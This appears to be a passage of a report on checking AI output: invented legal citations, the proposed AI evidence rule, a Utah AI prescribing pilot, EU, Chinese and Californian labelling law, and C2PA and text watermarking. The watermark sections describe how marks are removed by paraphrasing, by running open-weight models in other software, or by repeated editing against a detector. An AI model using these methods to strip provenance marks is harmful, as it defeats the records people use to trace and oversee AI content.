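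The decline also isn't universal. A British tracker of confirmed and suspected cases listed 76 on 3 September 2026 (Lee, 2026, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) and 100 eight weeks later (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

These counts don't show how common invented citations are, because they include only the ones that somebody caught and a court mentioned. *A Typology of Typos* (Sobel, Liu and Park, 2026) searched millions of American filings from 2015 to 2025 for invalid citations. It found that about 6% of citations were defective every year, both before and after ChatGPT's release.

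This finding doesn't rule out errors added by AI. If the filings contained 20 million citations and AI had invented 5,000 of them, the share of defective citations would rise from 6% to 6.025%, too small a change to notice. But the finding does put the problem in proportion, and it supports Charlotin's own view that there are not that many cases, all things considered. An invented case is arguably worse than a wrong page number, though, since a reader can usually find the right page.

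Sobel and colleagues conclude that courts should not treat an error differently because AI produced it. A duty to verify every authority is consistent with that view. Limiting the duty to AI-assisted filings would conflict with it and give people a reason to hide that they used AI.

### AI output as evidence

Lawyers may also want to use AI output as evidence. Suppose a police officer runs a photograph through a face-recognition program and tells the jury that the program matched it to the defendant. If an expert witness relied on the program, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence would require the side calling the expert to show that the method was reliable. The officer is not an expert and may not know how the program works, so Rule 702 does not clearly apply.

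In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. It would have applied Rule 702's standards to "machine-generated" evidence presented without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafted the rule, held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. Most commentators thought "machine-generated" was too broad. A few saw no problem to solve yet, but the American Civil Liberties Union and others replied that the problem already existed, especially in criminal cases.

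In May 2026 the committee declined to recommend the rule and revised it for further study. The new draft covers only artificial intelligence. The party offering the evidence would have to show that it will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. Making this showing would ordinarily require an expert. In exceptional circumstances the judge could accept other proof, and commentators had suggested unbiased validation tests. The other side would also get reasonable notice.

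The committee scheduled a symposium for October on whether any such rule is necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. As of December 2026, no such rule is in force.

Bellin (2026), in *Evidence Law's AI Problem and the Hearsay Solution*, thinks the existing rules can handle experts and forgeries but agrees that they leave a gap, since no rule squarely stops a witness from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant did it. Bellin looks to the rule against hearsay, which generally excludes statements made outside court. The committee doubts that this rule applies, because its remedy is to cross-examine whoever made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine a program. But that could also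 be a reason to exclude the statement until someone who can answer questions vouches for it. The revised Rule 707 would usually have much the same result, since it ordinarily requires an expert.

### A hundred prescriptions, then five hundred

Utah requires physicians to check an AI's prescriptions, but less closely as evidence accumulates. Since 5 October 2026, a state-approved pilot has let an AI from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

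How much can a clean record at each stage show? If the AI makes errors at a true rate p, and one patient's case tells us nothing about the next, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record. That rate is 2.95% for 100 cases and 0.60% for 500, or roughly 3 divided by n. So even after 500 faultless decisions, the AI might get six prescriptions in every 1,000 wrong. That is probably acceptable for acne creams, where a typical mistake means irritated skin or a few wasted months, but it would not be for blood thinners. The short list of treatments limits how bad an error can be, so it does as much for safety as the reviews do.

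The calculation assumes that the physician notices every error. A physician who notices half of them could find none in 500 cases even if the true error rate were 1.2%. Rare, serious errors are also unlikely to appear in the first 500 cases. If one prescription in 1,000 is dangerous, there is a 61% chance that none of the first 500 is.

A clean record also applies only to the model and patients tested. Suppose that 10 of the 500 patients are pregnant, and that the list includes a cream they should not use. Ten correct decisions are compatible with an error rate of up to 26% for pregnant patients, even if the overall record is clean. If more pregnant patients later join the pilot, the overall error rate could rise without any change to the AI. A sensible rule would count cases separately for each group in which a mistake would be serious, and keep requiring the physician's approval until each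 group had enough cases.

Replacing the model raises a similar problem, because the 500 reviews were of the old model's decisions. Repeating all the reviews would be safe but slow. The company could instead run the 500 saved cases through the new model and have a physician review only the decisions that changed. If 15 changed, the review would take an afternoon. This would not catch new mistakes on kinds of patients the saved cases don't include, so the weekly sample still matters.

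Checking a small sample is a slow way to detect a decline in accuracy. Suppose the AI treats 1,000 patients a week, the physician checks 20 of them, and an update raises the error rate from 0.5% to 2%. Only about a third of the weekly samples will then contain an error, so the first one takes three weeks on average to appear, by which point about 60 patients have had a wrong prescription. Even then, one error is weak evidence of a decline, because at the old rate about one weekly sample in ten would have contained an error.

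### Journals, conferences and consultants

Research has had weaker checks than the Utah pilot. Authors are responsible for their references, but Zhao and colleagues found that most invented ones go undetected. Journals also rarely correct them, so authors who did not check their references have usually faced no penalty.

Penalties for unchecked AI output are getting heavier. The machine-learning conference ICLR told authors for its 2026 meeting that they were responsible for whatever a language model contributed, and that it could reject a paper without review for false content. In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose submission contains indisputable evidence that nobody checked a model's output. Such evidence includes invented references and chatbot messages to the user left in the text. After the ban, the authors need acceptance from a peer-reviewed venue before they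 can post again.

When the detection company GPTZero found about 100 invented references in papers accepted for NeurIPS 2025, the organisers replied that wrong references do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. That is true, but an invented reference is good evidence that the authors did not read what they cited, and a referee has no easy way to find out what else they skipped. ArXiv's ban makes more sense as a penalty for not checking than for the reference itself.

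In consultancy, the client usually has to find the errors. Australia's employment department paid Deloitte about A$440,000 for a review of the computer system behind its welfare penalties, and published the report in 2025. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte disclosed in a corrected version that it had used a GPT-4o system, and in October it agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The department said the recommendations had not changed.

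Nobody whose job was to check the report caught the errors, and the penalty came only because an outsider happened to know the literature. The penalty was not a lasting warning to the industry either. In June 2026, *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...AI* (Hale, 2026) described the same failure at a rival firm. A client could do better by writing the five parts into the contract. For example, the contract might require the consultant to supply a copy of every source with the report, and to lose a tenth of the fee for each source that does not exist.

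### Rules that apply before release

All these rules leave the checking to the user. A regulator could instead require the developer to show, before release, that the model is good enough. Marchal and colleagues list demonstrable competence as one of three verifiable properties a trustworthy epistemic agent needs, and propose competence thresholds for each domain. An agent would have to pass in medicine before giving medical advice, regardless of its score in law. This answers Karnatak and colleagues' worry that success on one task is weak evidence of success on the next, at least if the domains are narrow enough.

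Testing a model costs more when each narrow domain needs its own test. To show with 95% confidence that a model is right at least 99% of the time in each domain, a tester needs 299 correct answers in a row, or 473 questions if the model is allowed one mistake. Such tests are easy to run in mathematics, but in medicine several specialists might have to agree on the right answer to every question. Each test also needs new questions, because the developer may have trained the model on the old ones.

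Scoring models on accuracy alone would reward guessing. The error penalty that Kalai and colleagues propose would suit a threshold test well, and a regulator could set it higher where mistakes do more harm. With a confidence threshold of 95%, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 19, and declining to answer scores 0. A model that answers every question and gets 90% right averages 0.9 − 0.1 × 19 = −1.0, and fails. A model that answers 70% of the questions and gets 98% of those right averages 0.7 × (0.98 − 0.02 × 19) = +0.42. The second model gives fewer right answers (69% of all questions), but a doctor could rely on the answers it gives.

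The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has taken a softer approach with its voluntary *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024). The profile uses "confabulation" to mean confidently stated but false content, and warns that a model may also invent the logic or citations that seem to support its answer. It suggests that organisations check the sources in a model's output before and after deployment, and avoid judging a model's abilities from narrow or anecdotal tests. It sets no pass mark or penalty.

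The EU's AI Act is binding, but its human oversight requirements concern people's ability to oversee a model more than the model's accuracy. Developers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must design them so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. The Act also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Fines for violations can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

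These duties were due to start in August 2026, but amendments agreed that year moved the date to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. The duties mostly don't apply to a general chatbot that answers a question about kidney disease. Even where they do apply, a supervisor can have every power the Act requires and never use it. The Act is more concrete about identifying people from biometric data, such as their faces, where two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

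### Reviewers who stop looking

A reviewer who has just approved 200 correct prescriptions does not expect the next one to be wrong. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, a task modelled on airport baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reading a prescription is a different task, but better models create the same conditions by making errors rarer. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also warn that fluent text makes it easy to skip evaluating it.

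Airports keep screeners alert by projecting images of fake weapons onto their displays. A clinic could do the same by slipping known errors into the AI output that physicians review, then removing them before they reach a patient. This would also measure how many errors reviewers miss. If a physician catches 14 of 20 planted errors and finds seven real ones, there were probably about ten real errors, and three got through. The estimate assumes that planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones, so they should come from mistakes that models have made.

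Another remedy is to have the physician decide on some cases before seeing the AI's choice. This takes longer, so it suits a small sample better than all 500 patients.

### What checking costs

For some work, AI may save no time if someone has to check everything it produces. Checking a literature review properly can take as long as writing one, in which case it makes sense to use AI only for drafts or not at all. But few other outputs need as much checking.

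Suppose a clinic has time to check 190 of an AI's 1,000 decisions. It classes 100 of the 1,000 as risky and expects an error rate of 5% among those and 0.5% among the other 900, or about 9.5 errors in total. If it is right, checking 190 decisions at random would catch 1.8 errors on average. Checking all 100 risky decisions and a random 90 of the rest would catch about 5.5, and those would probably be the more harmful ones. The random 90 also test the sorting, so if they contain more errors than expected, the clinic has misjudged which decisions are risky.

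Software can do much of the routine checking. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson built a test set of 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs with planted errors. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports that GPT-5 caught 82.8% of the errors when it could search legal databases and the web, nearly 20 percentage points more than without searching. It caught every citation to a nonexistent case and 84% of the passages that misrepresented a real one. It also found more than ten mistakes that people had made in briefs written before language models.

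A checker also has to avoid raising too many false alarms. If 60 of 1,000 citations are defective, as in Sobel and colleagues' data, a checker that catches 82.8% of the defective ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest (a rate assumed for illustration) would flag about 97. A lawyer could then correct about 50 of the 60 errors by looking up only the flagged citations, roughly a tenth of the total. Looking a case up in a database is also an independent check, because a database does not invent plausible names as a model can. Asking a second model to answer from memory would be a much weaker check.

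### Signatures and easy targets

People can sign a document without checking it. *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a Law360 article, describes a Delaware case in which a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief that cited authorities invented by AI. One of them, the local counsel, said the brief had arrived at the last minute. He took responsibility for its errors, and the judge fined only the other two. Requiring someone in that position to sign a further certificate would probably not lead them to read more of the brief.

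The signature still settles in advance who answers for an error. To get filers to check their citations, a court could ask for something that is hard to produce without checking, such as a link to each case and the passage that supports the claim. The judge's staff could then confirm a citation in seconds. For this to be fair, people representing themselves would need free access to the cases.

The last objection, and the hardest to answer, is that rules tend to target whatever is easy to check, and people then fix only that. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed the quotation marks from fabricated quotations but left the false statements of law in place. In an Oregon case, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, someone deleted the fake cases but kept the legal claims they had supported, which the court called a coverup. Looking up the names of cited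 cases tests only what Sobel and colleagues call referential validity, which means that a citation leads to a real authority. It doesn't test propositional validity, which means that the citation describes that authority defensibly.

Courts can at least combine the two kinds of check. Software can confirm that every cited authority exists, and a person can closely read a few chosen at random after the brief is filed. If a brief misrepresents 5 of its 50 cases, reading 10 random cases has a 69% chance of exposing at least one misrepresentation. That is a serious risk for a lawyer if courts punish misrepresenting a real case as heavily as citing a fake one.

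Outside legal work, it is harder to know what to sample. A consultant's report can cite real sources and describe each one fairly, yet omit studies that contradict its conclusions. Reading ten of its references closely would not reveal the omission. Someone who knows the subject would have to search for what is missing. Rudge came to doubt Deloitte's report this way, though no one had hired him to check it.

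## Standards for recording where content and claims came from

Rudge caught Deloitte's errors because he knew the literature. A reader who doesn't know it needs a record of where the report's statements came from. The word "provenance" can refer to two kinds of record. Content provenance is a record of who or what made a text or image and what happened to it afterwards. Claim provenance is a record of the evidence behind a particular sentence.

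Suppose a health article states that drug A is safe for people with kidney disease. A watermark could show that a model wrote the sentence, but this hardly helps a reader judge whether it is true, since models and doctors both write true and false sentences. A link to the trial behind the sentence is more useful, because a reader who follows it may discover that the trial excluded patients with kidney disease and so doesn't support the conclusion. Only claim provenance, the record of where a claim came from, can expose a reasoning error like this. Marchal and colleagues likewise warn against treating AI generation as a sign that content is untrustworthy, and add that a real image can mislead when someone takes it out of context.

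The laws that have come into force since 2025 deal almost entirely with content provenance.

### How an image gets a signed record

The main standard for images, audio and video comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Most products call the standard's records Content Credentials. C2PA's *Content Credentials* gives the example of a photograph taken with a camera that supports the standard.

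1. The camera writes a set of statements, called assertions, about itself and the picture, and adds a thumbnail.
2. It calculates a hash of the picture, a short code that changes if even one pixel does.
3. It makes a list containing a hash of every assertion and signs the list with a private key. A trusted time-stamp can show when it signed.
4. It stores the whole package, called a manifest, inside the image file.

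If a photographer then crops the picture in an editing program, the old hash no longer matches, so the program adds a new manifest with a new hash. It can keep the earlier manifest as part of the file's history. C2PA recommends adding manifests only at significant moments, such as when the user exports the finished picture, because each signature takes work to make and check.

To check a file, software recalculates the hashes, compares them with the signed list and tests the signature with the signer's public key. Altering the picture or an assertion changes a hash, and altering the list invalidates the signature. A forger could still write a new manifest and sign it with another key, so the standard relies on a separate list of trusted signers, and a checker can disregard signatures from anyone else.

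Losing a record is much easier than forging one. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, converting a file, saving it again or taking a screenshot can remove the metadata. A partial remedy is a watermark or fingerprint of the picture that survives moderate changes, which C2PA calls a soft binding. Software can use it to look up the lost manifest in a database, if somebody kept a copy there.

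### Hiding a pattern in word choice

Text that someone pastes into an email can't carry a manifest, so developers put a pattern into the words. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes the simplest scheme. Before the model picks each word (in practice, each token), the generator uses a secret key and the preceding word to split the vocabulary into two random halves, then makes the words in one half more likely. The split changes with each word, so readers don't notice the pattern. A detector with the key can recreate each split and count how many words came from the favoured half.

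In a text of T words by someone without the key, about T/2 will be favoured by chance. The detector calculates how far the count exceeds that, in standard deviations:

z = (favoured words − T/2) / √(T/4).

If 130 of 200 words are favoured, z = 30 / 7.07, or about 4.2. Chance alone would produce a count that high in roughly 15 of every million human passages. That is strong evidence when checking one suspicious essay, but a service that scanned every essay in a country would still accuse some innocent students.

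The simple scheme slightly distorts what the model writes. Suppose the generator multiplies the probability of each favoured word by seven, then rescales the probabilities so they sum to one. If the model would have chosen one word 10% of the time and its only alternative 90% of the time, the first word now appears about 16% of the time on average, because it is sometimes favoured when the alternative isn't.

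Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, published in 2024, avoids this distortion. In its simplest form, the generator draws two candidate words using the model's own probabilities. It uses the key and the preceding words to score each candidate 0 or 1, then picks the higher-scoring one, breaking ties at random. Averaged over many contexts, a word with a 10% probability still appears 10% of the time. But the text contains more words that score 1 than chance would produce. When two words are equally likely, the chosen word scores 1 in 62.5% of cases instead of 50%. The full method runs several of these rounds, which strengthens the pattern.

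Claude uses a version of SynthID. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) compares it to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves are just as random for the players, but someone who knows where in pi the game started can recognise them afterwards.

### Where detection fails

A text watermark can be embedded only where more than one word would fit. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called *Principia*", only "Mathematica" is right, so the watermarking key cannot influence the choice. The same is true of the 97 in "8,051 is 83 times 97". Short factual answers are therefore among the hardest to detect by watermark, even though readers might want to trace them.

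Detection is also more reliable for longer texts. If 65% of the words are favoured, an 800-word text has a z-score of 8.5, but a 50-word passage has a z-score of only 2.1, which about one in 60 human-written passages of that length would reach by chance.

Paraphrasing weakens the watermark because each word's score depends on the word before it. If someone replaces 30% of the words at random, only 49% of adjacent pairs stay intact (0.7 × 0.7), and only those pairs still show the pattern. In the 200-word text, the expected count drops from 130 to about 115, and z drops from 4.2 to 2.1. The 800-word text would still have a z of 4.2 after the same replacements, though a complete rewrite would remove the watermark from either text. Any faithful paraphrase would still contain the false claim about drug A.

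Open-weight models leave a bigger gap. The watermark usually comes from the software that picks the words, so anyone who downloads a model can avoid the watermark by running the model with other software. They can also use that model to reword text from a watermarked one.

A positive result means only that Claude was probably involved. As Anthropic acknowledges, it doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it, and a negative result doesn't show that a person wrote the text. Proofreading usually changes too few words for the watermark to be detected, but a translation carries the full watermark because Claude chooses every word. A company's own press release could therefore be marked as AI output if Claude translated it, a problem that Axios raised in *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026).

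Most readers can't run the test. Anthropic limits its text detector to eligible organisations, such as regulators, fact-checkers and independent researchers, though it plans to widen access. One reason for caution is that anyone with unrestricted access to a detector could keep editing a text until the mark disappeared.

### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable way, so that software can detect it as AI-generated. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had a grace period, which ended on 2 December (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Content in circulation before August needs no mark. The Act also exempts tools that only assist with standard editing.

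Organisations that use AI systems have separate duties to disclose deepfakes and to label AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. They do not have to label the text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A news site whose editor approved the article about drug A therefore does not have to label it, even if the editor read it carelessly and missed the error.

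The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out one way for companies to comply. Because no single technique is good enough, images, audio, video and formatted documents need both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Plain text needs only the watermark, and very short text is exempt. *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the drafters discussed the threshold with major providers and set it at 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. A chatbot's answer can easily be short enough to be exempt and still give a wrong dose.

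Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties in the Act are binding. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI (European Commission, 2026). The Commission's published list does not include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI or xAI. A common rule also removes a commercial reason not to watermark. According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI dropped earlier plans for a watermark after almost 30% of ChatGPT users in a company survey said they would use ChatGPT less if it had one.

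China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024. A 2025 amendment moved the Act's start date to 2 August 2026 and added duties for platforms and camera makers that take effect later.

| | EU | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | August 2026, or December for older systems | September 2025 | August 2026 for large AI providers |
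| Content | Text, images, audio, video | Text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes | Images, audio, video |
| Hidden mark | Required | Required in file metadata | Required |
| Visible label | Deepfakes and some public-interest text | Chatbot text, synthetic voices, altered faces and similar content | Providers must offer users the option |
| Online platforms | Encouraged to keep marks | Must check for marks and label posts | Large ones must show provenance data from 2027 |

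The Chinese rules are the most demanding for platforms, which must sort posts into confirmed, possible and suspected AI content. California's rules don't cover text, so they would not apply to the article about drug A. But they require the hidden mark in an image to include the name and version of the AI system, while the EU code makes details beyond AI origin optional. Recording the version is useful if that version later turns out to be faulty.

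Anyone checking a text of unknown origin currently has to try each developer's detector in turn. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, notes that signatories to the EU code must make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027. This will save time but also bring more false alarms. If ten detectors each wrongly flag one human text in 1,000, together they wrongly flag about one in 100.

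### How a sentence gets its citation

AI systems commonly attach sources to an answer in one of three ways. They can search first and write from the documents they find, write first and then look for documents that seem to match, or produce references from memory, which is how they come to invent them. Even a model that searches first may combine two sources into a conclusion that neither supports, or put a link after the wrong sentence.

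Auditors usually split an answer into separate statements and check whether the cited page supports each one. Wu and colleagues (2025) did this for medical answers in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*. The best system they tested was GPT-4o with web search, but its cited sources failed to support about 30% of its statements, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

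Those two figures suggest that unsupported statements cluster in the same answers. If each statement in a five-statement answer independently had a 30% chance of lacking support, 83% of answers would contain at least one unsupported statement. So a reader who finds that one link doesn't support its sentence has reason to be more suspicious of the other links in that answer.

News and research tools did no better in 2025. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters assess answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists found serious sourcing problems, including missing and misleading attributions, in 31% of the answers. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues audited search engines and "deep research" agents, which spend minutes reading before they write a long report. Depending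 on the system, 40% to 80% of citations supported the statements they were attached to.

All three audits predate the current models, which probably cite better. The figures also don't measure how often the answers were false, since a true statement can carry the wrong link and a false one can match a source that is itself wrong. But a citation that doesn't support the statement does harm even when the statement is true, because it gives readers confidence that the source doesn't justify.

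### A closer link between claims and evidence

A reader given a link to a 16-page paper still has to find the relevant passage. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built an interface that finds it for them. A model breaks the source papers and its own answer into single claims, and the software matches the two sets. It then shows which claims in the answer have no support and which claims in the papers the answer left out. Showing what was left out helps because readers find omissions hard to notice, but the interface can only reveal omissions from papers that someone has already loaded.

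In a test on human-annotated abstracts, the extraction step found 88% of the claims. A missed claim could make a well-supported sentence look unsupported.

To test whether the interface changes what people do, the team recruited NASA researchers and analysed results from 26 of them. Each had to improve two drafts of about 300 words that a model had written about papers on Mars exploration. They used PaperTrail for one draft and ordinary source links for the other.

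| | Source links | PaperTrail | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | 0.015 |
| Reliance on the draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.313 |
| Confidence in the edited text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | 0.525 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | 0.026 |

PaperTrail made people trust the model less, but they kept just as much of its text. Martin-Boyle and colleagues attribute this to time pressure and mental effort. Participants had about 20 minutes per draft and found the interface cluttered. The drop in trust is reasonably solid, since it would narrowly remain statistically significant after correcting for testing three main outcomes.

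The reliance result is less informative than it looks, because the score is roughly 1 minus the share of the draft's main words that a participant changed. Someone who corrects the one wrong number in a 150-word draft scores 0.993, the same as someone who swaps one harmless adjective. PaperTrail might have helped people change the right words without changing more of them, which the study did not measure. With 26 participants, the study could also have missed a modest change in reliance. Still, the finding fits the experiments on fact-checking tools described earlier, in which many people never checked. A better record helps only if people use it, and a researcher with 20 minutes may reasonably decide not to.

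### Tracing a claim back to its data

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes a much larger record, which would let anyone who sees a claim look up the full chain of sources behind it. Software would split documents into individual claims and trace each one through successive citations until it reached original data or somebody's judgement. It would rate the reliability of each link in the chain and store the results in public databases, where people could object to particular links.

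For the sentence about drug A, the trail might run from the article to a review, then to a trial, and then to the trial's list of excluded patients. A trail could also show that apparently separate sources are the same one. Five papers that cite Williamson's phantom article look like five pieces of support, but all their trails end at the same nonexistent document.

Forethought sees no obvious technical obstacle, but errors build up along a trail. If software interprets each link correctly 95% of the time, it gets a six-link trail entirely right only 74% of the time. The software would have to show the original passage at every step so that a person could check the most important link.

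Cost is another limit. Forethought estimates that a related tool, which would examine every sentence as someone reads, would use about 3 million tokens per hour of reading, costing at least $1 and possibly hundreds of dollars. Few people would pay that for themselves, but if 10,000 readers of a medical guideline shared a $100 analysis, each would pay one cent.

Getting people to adopt the system is probably the harder problem, because the system is most useful once it covers a large share of what people read. Forethought suggests starting with parts that are useful alone, such as a button that checks whether a paper really supports the sentence citing it. Reliability ratings, unlike links, also involve judgement. Two doctors can agree that a guideline is based on one small trial but disagree about how much to trust it, so it seems wise to keep the ratings separate from the links and let readers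 choose whose ratings to use.

An AI system that searches before writing could produce much of this trail automatically, as in the audit trails discussed earlier. Forethought would treat answers without sources as weak evidence, which would give developers an incentive to make their systems easier to audit.

### Credentials for agents and protected collections

When agents get information from other agents, the trail also has to identify those other agents. Marchal and colleagues propose verifiable agent credentials, which would carry a cryptographic signature and could list the agent's type, its owner or developer, the model version and the main data used to train it. For example, a hospital's agent that asks a literature agent about drug A would log the exact question, why it asked and its own credentials. The literature agent would return a signed answer with its sources and how it weighted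 them.

Credentials can also limit what an agent may do. A system could stop the literature agent from editing patient records because its credentials cover only searching, and could require a person to approve any wider access. If two agents gave conflicting answers, a third could examine both logs and decide between them. The system would need to log that decision too, because the third agent might make the same mistake as one of the others.

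A credential shows who is responsible for an agent, much as a doctor's licence number does, but it is not evidence that a particular answer is right or that the agent weighted its sources as it reported.

Provenance records need to lead to sources worth relying on. Marchal and colleagues suggest "knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections of basic scientific, historical and cultural knowledge that people have vetted. Libraries, universities and heritage organisations would maintain them, and both people and AI systems could use them as references. They could also give developers training text free of model output. Their main value is as an independent check. A drug reference compiled by pharmacists, for example, is unlikely to contain the same mistakes as a model.

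People would have to vet every entry, so the collections would grow slowly and would suit established facts better than new trial results. Vetters also make mistakes, which the protection would preserve, so a protected collection needs a way to correct entries and a public history of changes. It also matters who decides what goes in, because a single global collection could prematurely settle open questions, as a single model can. Marchal and colleagues favour both local and global collections, and want communities to have a say in how AI systems represent their knowledge.

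### When true records mislead

A valid provenance record can accompany a false claim. Suppose a model draws a chart that wrongly shows drug A is safe for kidney patients, and the software signs it correctly. The chart will pass every check, because the signature covers only the file's origin and history. A camera can likewise sign a genuine photograph of a screen that displays a fake. A reader who takes a "verified" badge to mean the content is true is worse off than one who saw no badge.

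Labels also affect how people see content without them. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found in *The Implied Truth Effect* that when some false headlines carried a warning, people thought the false headlines without one were more accurate. AI labels might work the same way. If half of 1,000 articles were AI-written and a system labelled 60% of those, 200 of the 700 unlabelled articles, or 29%, would still be AI-written. If the system labelled 95%, only 25 of the 525 unlabelled articles would be, about 5%, but readers would have got used to trusting unlabelled text, so the few people who evaded the system would gain more from doing so.

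The opposite error is to dismiss something true because a model helped with it. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that an "AI-generated" label lowered belief in headlines whether they were true or false, and whether a person or an AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. Such distrust could hurt people who write in a second language and use a model to translate, since the translation carries the watermark at full strength. A label that distinguished translation from writing would be fairer, but a text watermark can't show the difference, so the author would have to supply that information.

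Detailed records also threaten privacy. Marchal and colleagues warn that tracking authorship through a chain of custody could enable surveillance. A nurse who uses a chatbot to write an anonymous complaint about unsafe prescribing has good reason to avoid a mark that can be traced to their account. Claude's watermark contains no information about the user, and the EU code encourages companies to keep private information out of the metadata. China's rules allow providers to supply content without a visible label at a user's request, but providers must log who received it and keep the log for at least six months.

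Some of this conflict is avoidable. Readers of the complaint need to know which hospital records support it, but they can check those records without knowing who wrote the complaint. A newspaper could also confirm the nurse's identity privately and publish the article under its own name. The author's name matters little for claims that rest on evidence anyone can inspect, but it matters much more for eyewitness testimony, which rests on the witness's word.

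### Withdrawing an error

Claim records can help people correct a false claim once they learn that it is false, even if the records can't show whether it is true. Suppose a journal retracts the trial behind the sentence about drug A, and 1,000 web pages repeat its conclusion in different words. If those pages had claim records, a search for the trial would return the affected sentences, and software could notify each publisher the same day. Otherwise, somebody would have to find and read every page. The publishers would then have to decide whether other evidence still supports the sentence, because a retraction removes one reason to believe a claim but doesn't prove it false.

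If a developer finds that one version of a model confused two drugs during a particular month, users need to know which documents that version helped to write. The EU's minimum mark isn't enough, because it need only show that AI was involved. Users could identify the documents from a signed manifest with the version and date, or from an agent's credentials and logs. Marchal and colleagues want developers to log significant model updates publicly and to retract outputs that prove false.

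A withdrawal notice reaches only copies that still have a record of their source. If someone pastes the text into another page without its links, that page will stay wrong, and so will anyone who read the claim and remembered it.

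## Who sets the standards and who is liable

A publisher that withdraws a false claim has to accept somebody's judgement that it was false. Nobody will argue over an arithmetic error, but if the claim concerns a disputed drug trial, whoever makes that judgement also decides what thousands of people will read about the drug. A standard for AI systems would extend this power to every answer they give.

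The choice of standard matters even when everyone agrees on the facts. In the earlier example of a medical threshold test, the model that answered every question would win if the regulator counted only right answers, but it failed when the test deducted points for errors.

A developer gains from a test that its model passes, and a government may dislike true answers about its scandals. Doctors have good reasons to want a doctor to approve every AI prescription, but they also earn money from those approvals. Users want accurate answers, though many also like answers that agree with them.

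### An early proposal

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes standards that would require AI systems to be truthful, which means stating only what is true. It distinguishes this from honesty, which means stating only what the system believes.

Laws against fraud and perjury usually depend on whether the speaker intended to deceive, but it is unclear what a language model intends or whether it believes anything. A test of belief would also leave a loophole, because training a system to sell a drug could make it believe false claims that increase sales, and it would then pass the test. Evans and colleagues also reject a test based on harm, because tracing the consequences of a false statement is slow and expensive.

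No system can avoid every error, so "Truthful AI" proposes a ban on "negligent falsehoods", statements that AI systems of the day should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. Calling 8,051 prime would be negligent today, because any leading model can do the division. It would not be negligent to deny a drug's side effect years before researchers discovered it. Inventing someone's birthday is a harder case, because the model can't know the date but could recognise that it doesn't know. Stating a date without any caveat therefore looks negligent.

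Two kinds of institution would apply the standard. Certifiers would examine a system before release, which requires thorough access and some guarantee that the released version is the one they examined. Adjudicators would rule on individual statements challenged after release, which requires records of what the system wrote and in what context. Other organisations could act like consumer testers, trying to get released systems to state falsehoods and publishing the results. Evans and colleagues expect penalties to fall on whoever deploys the system.

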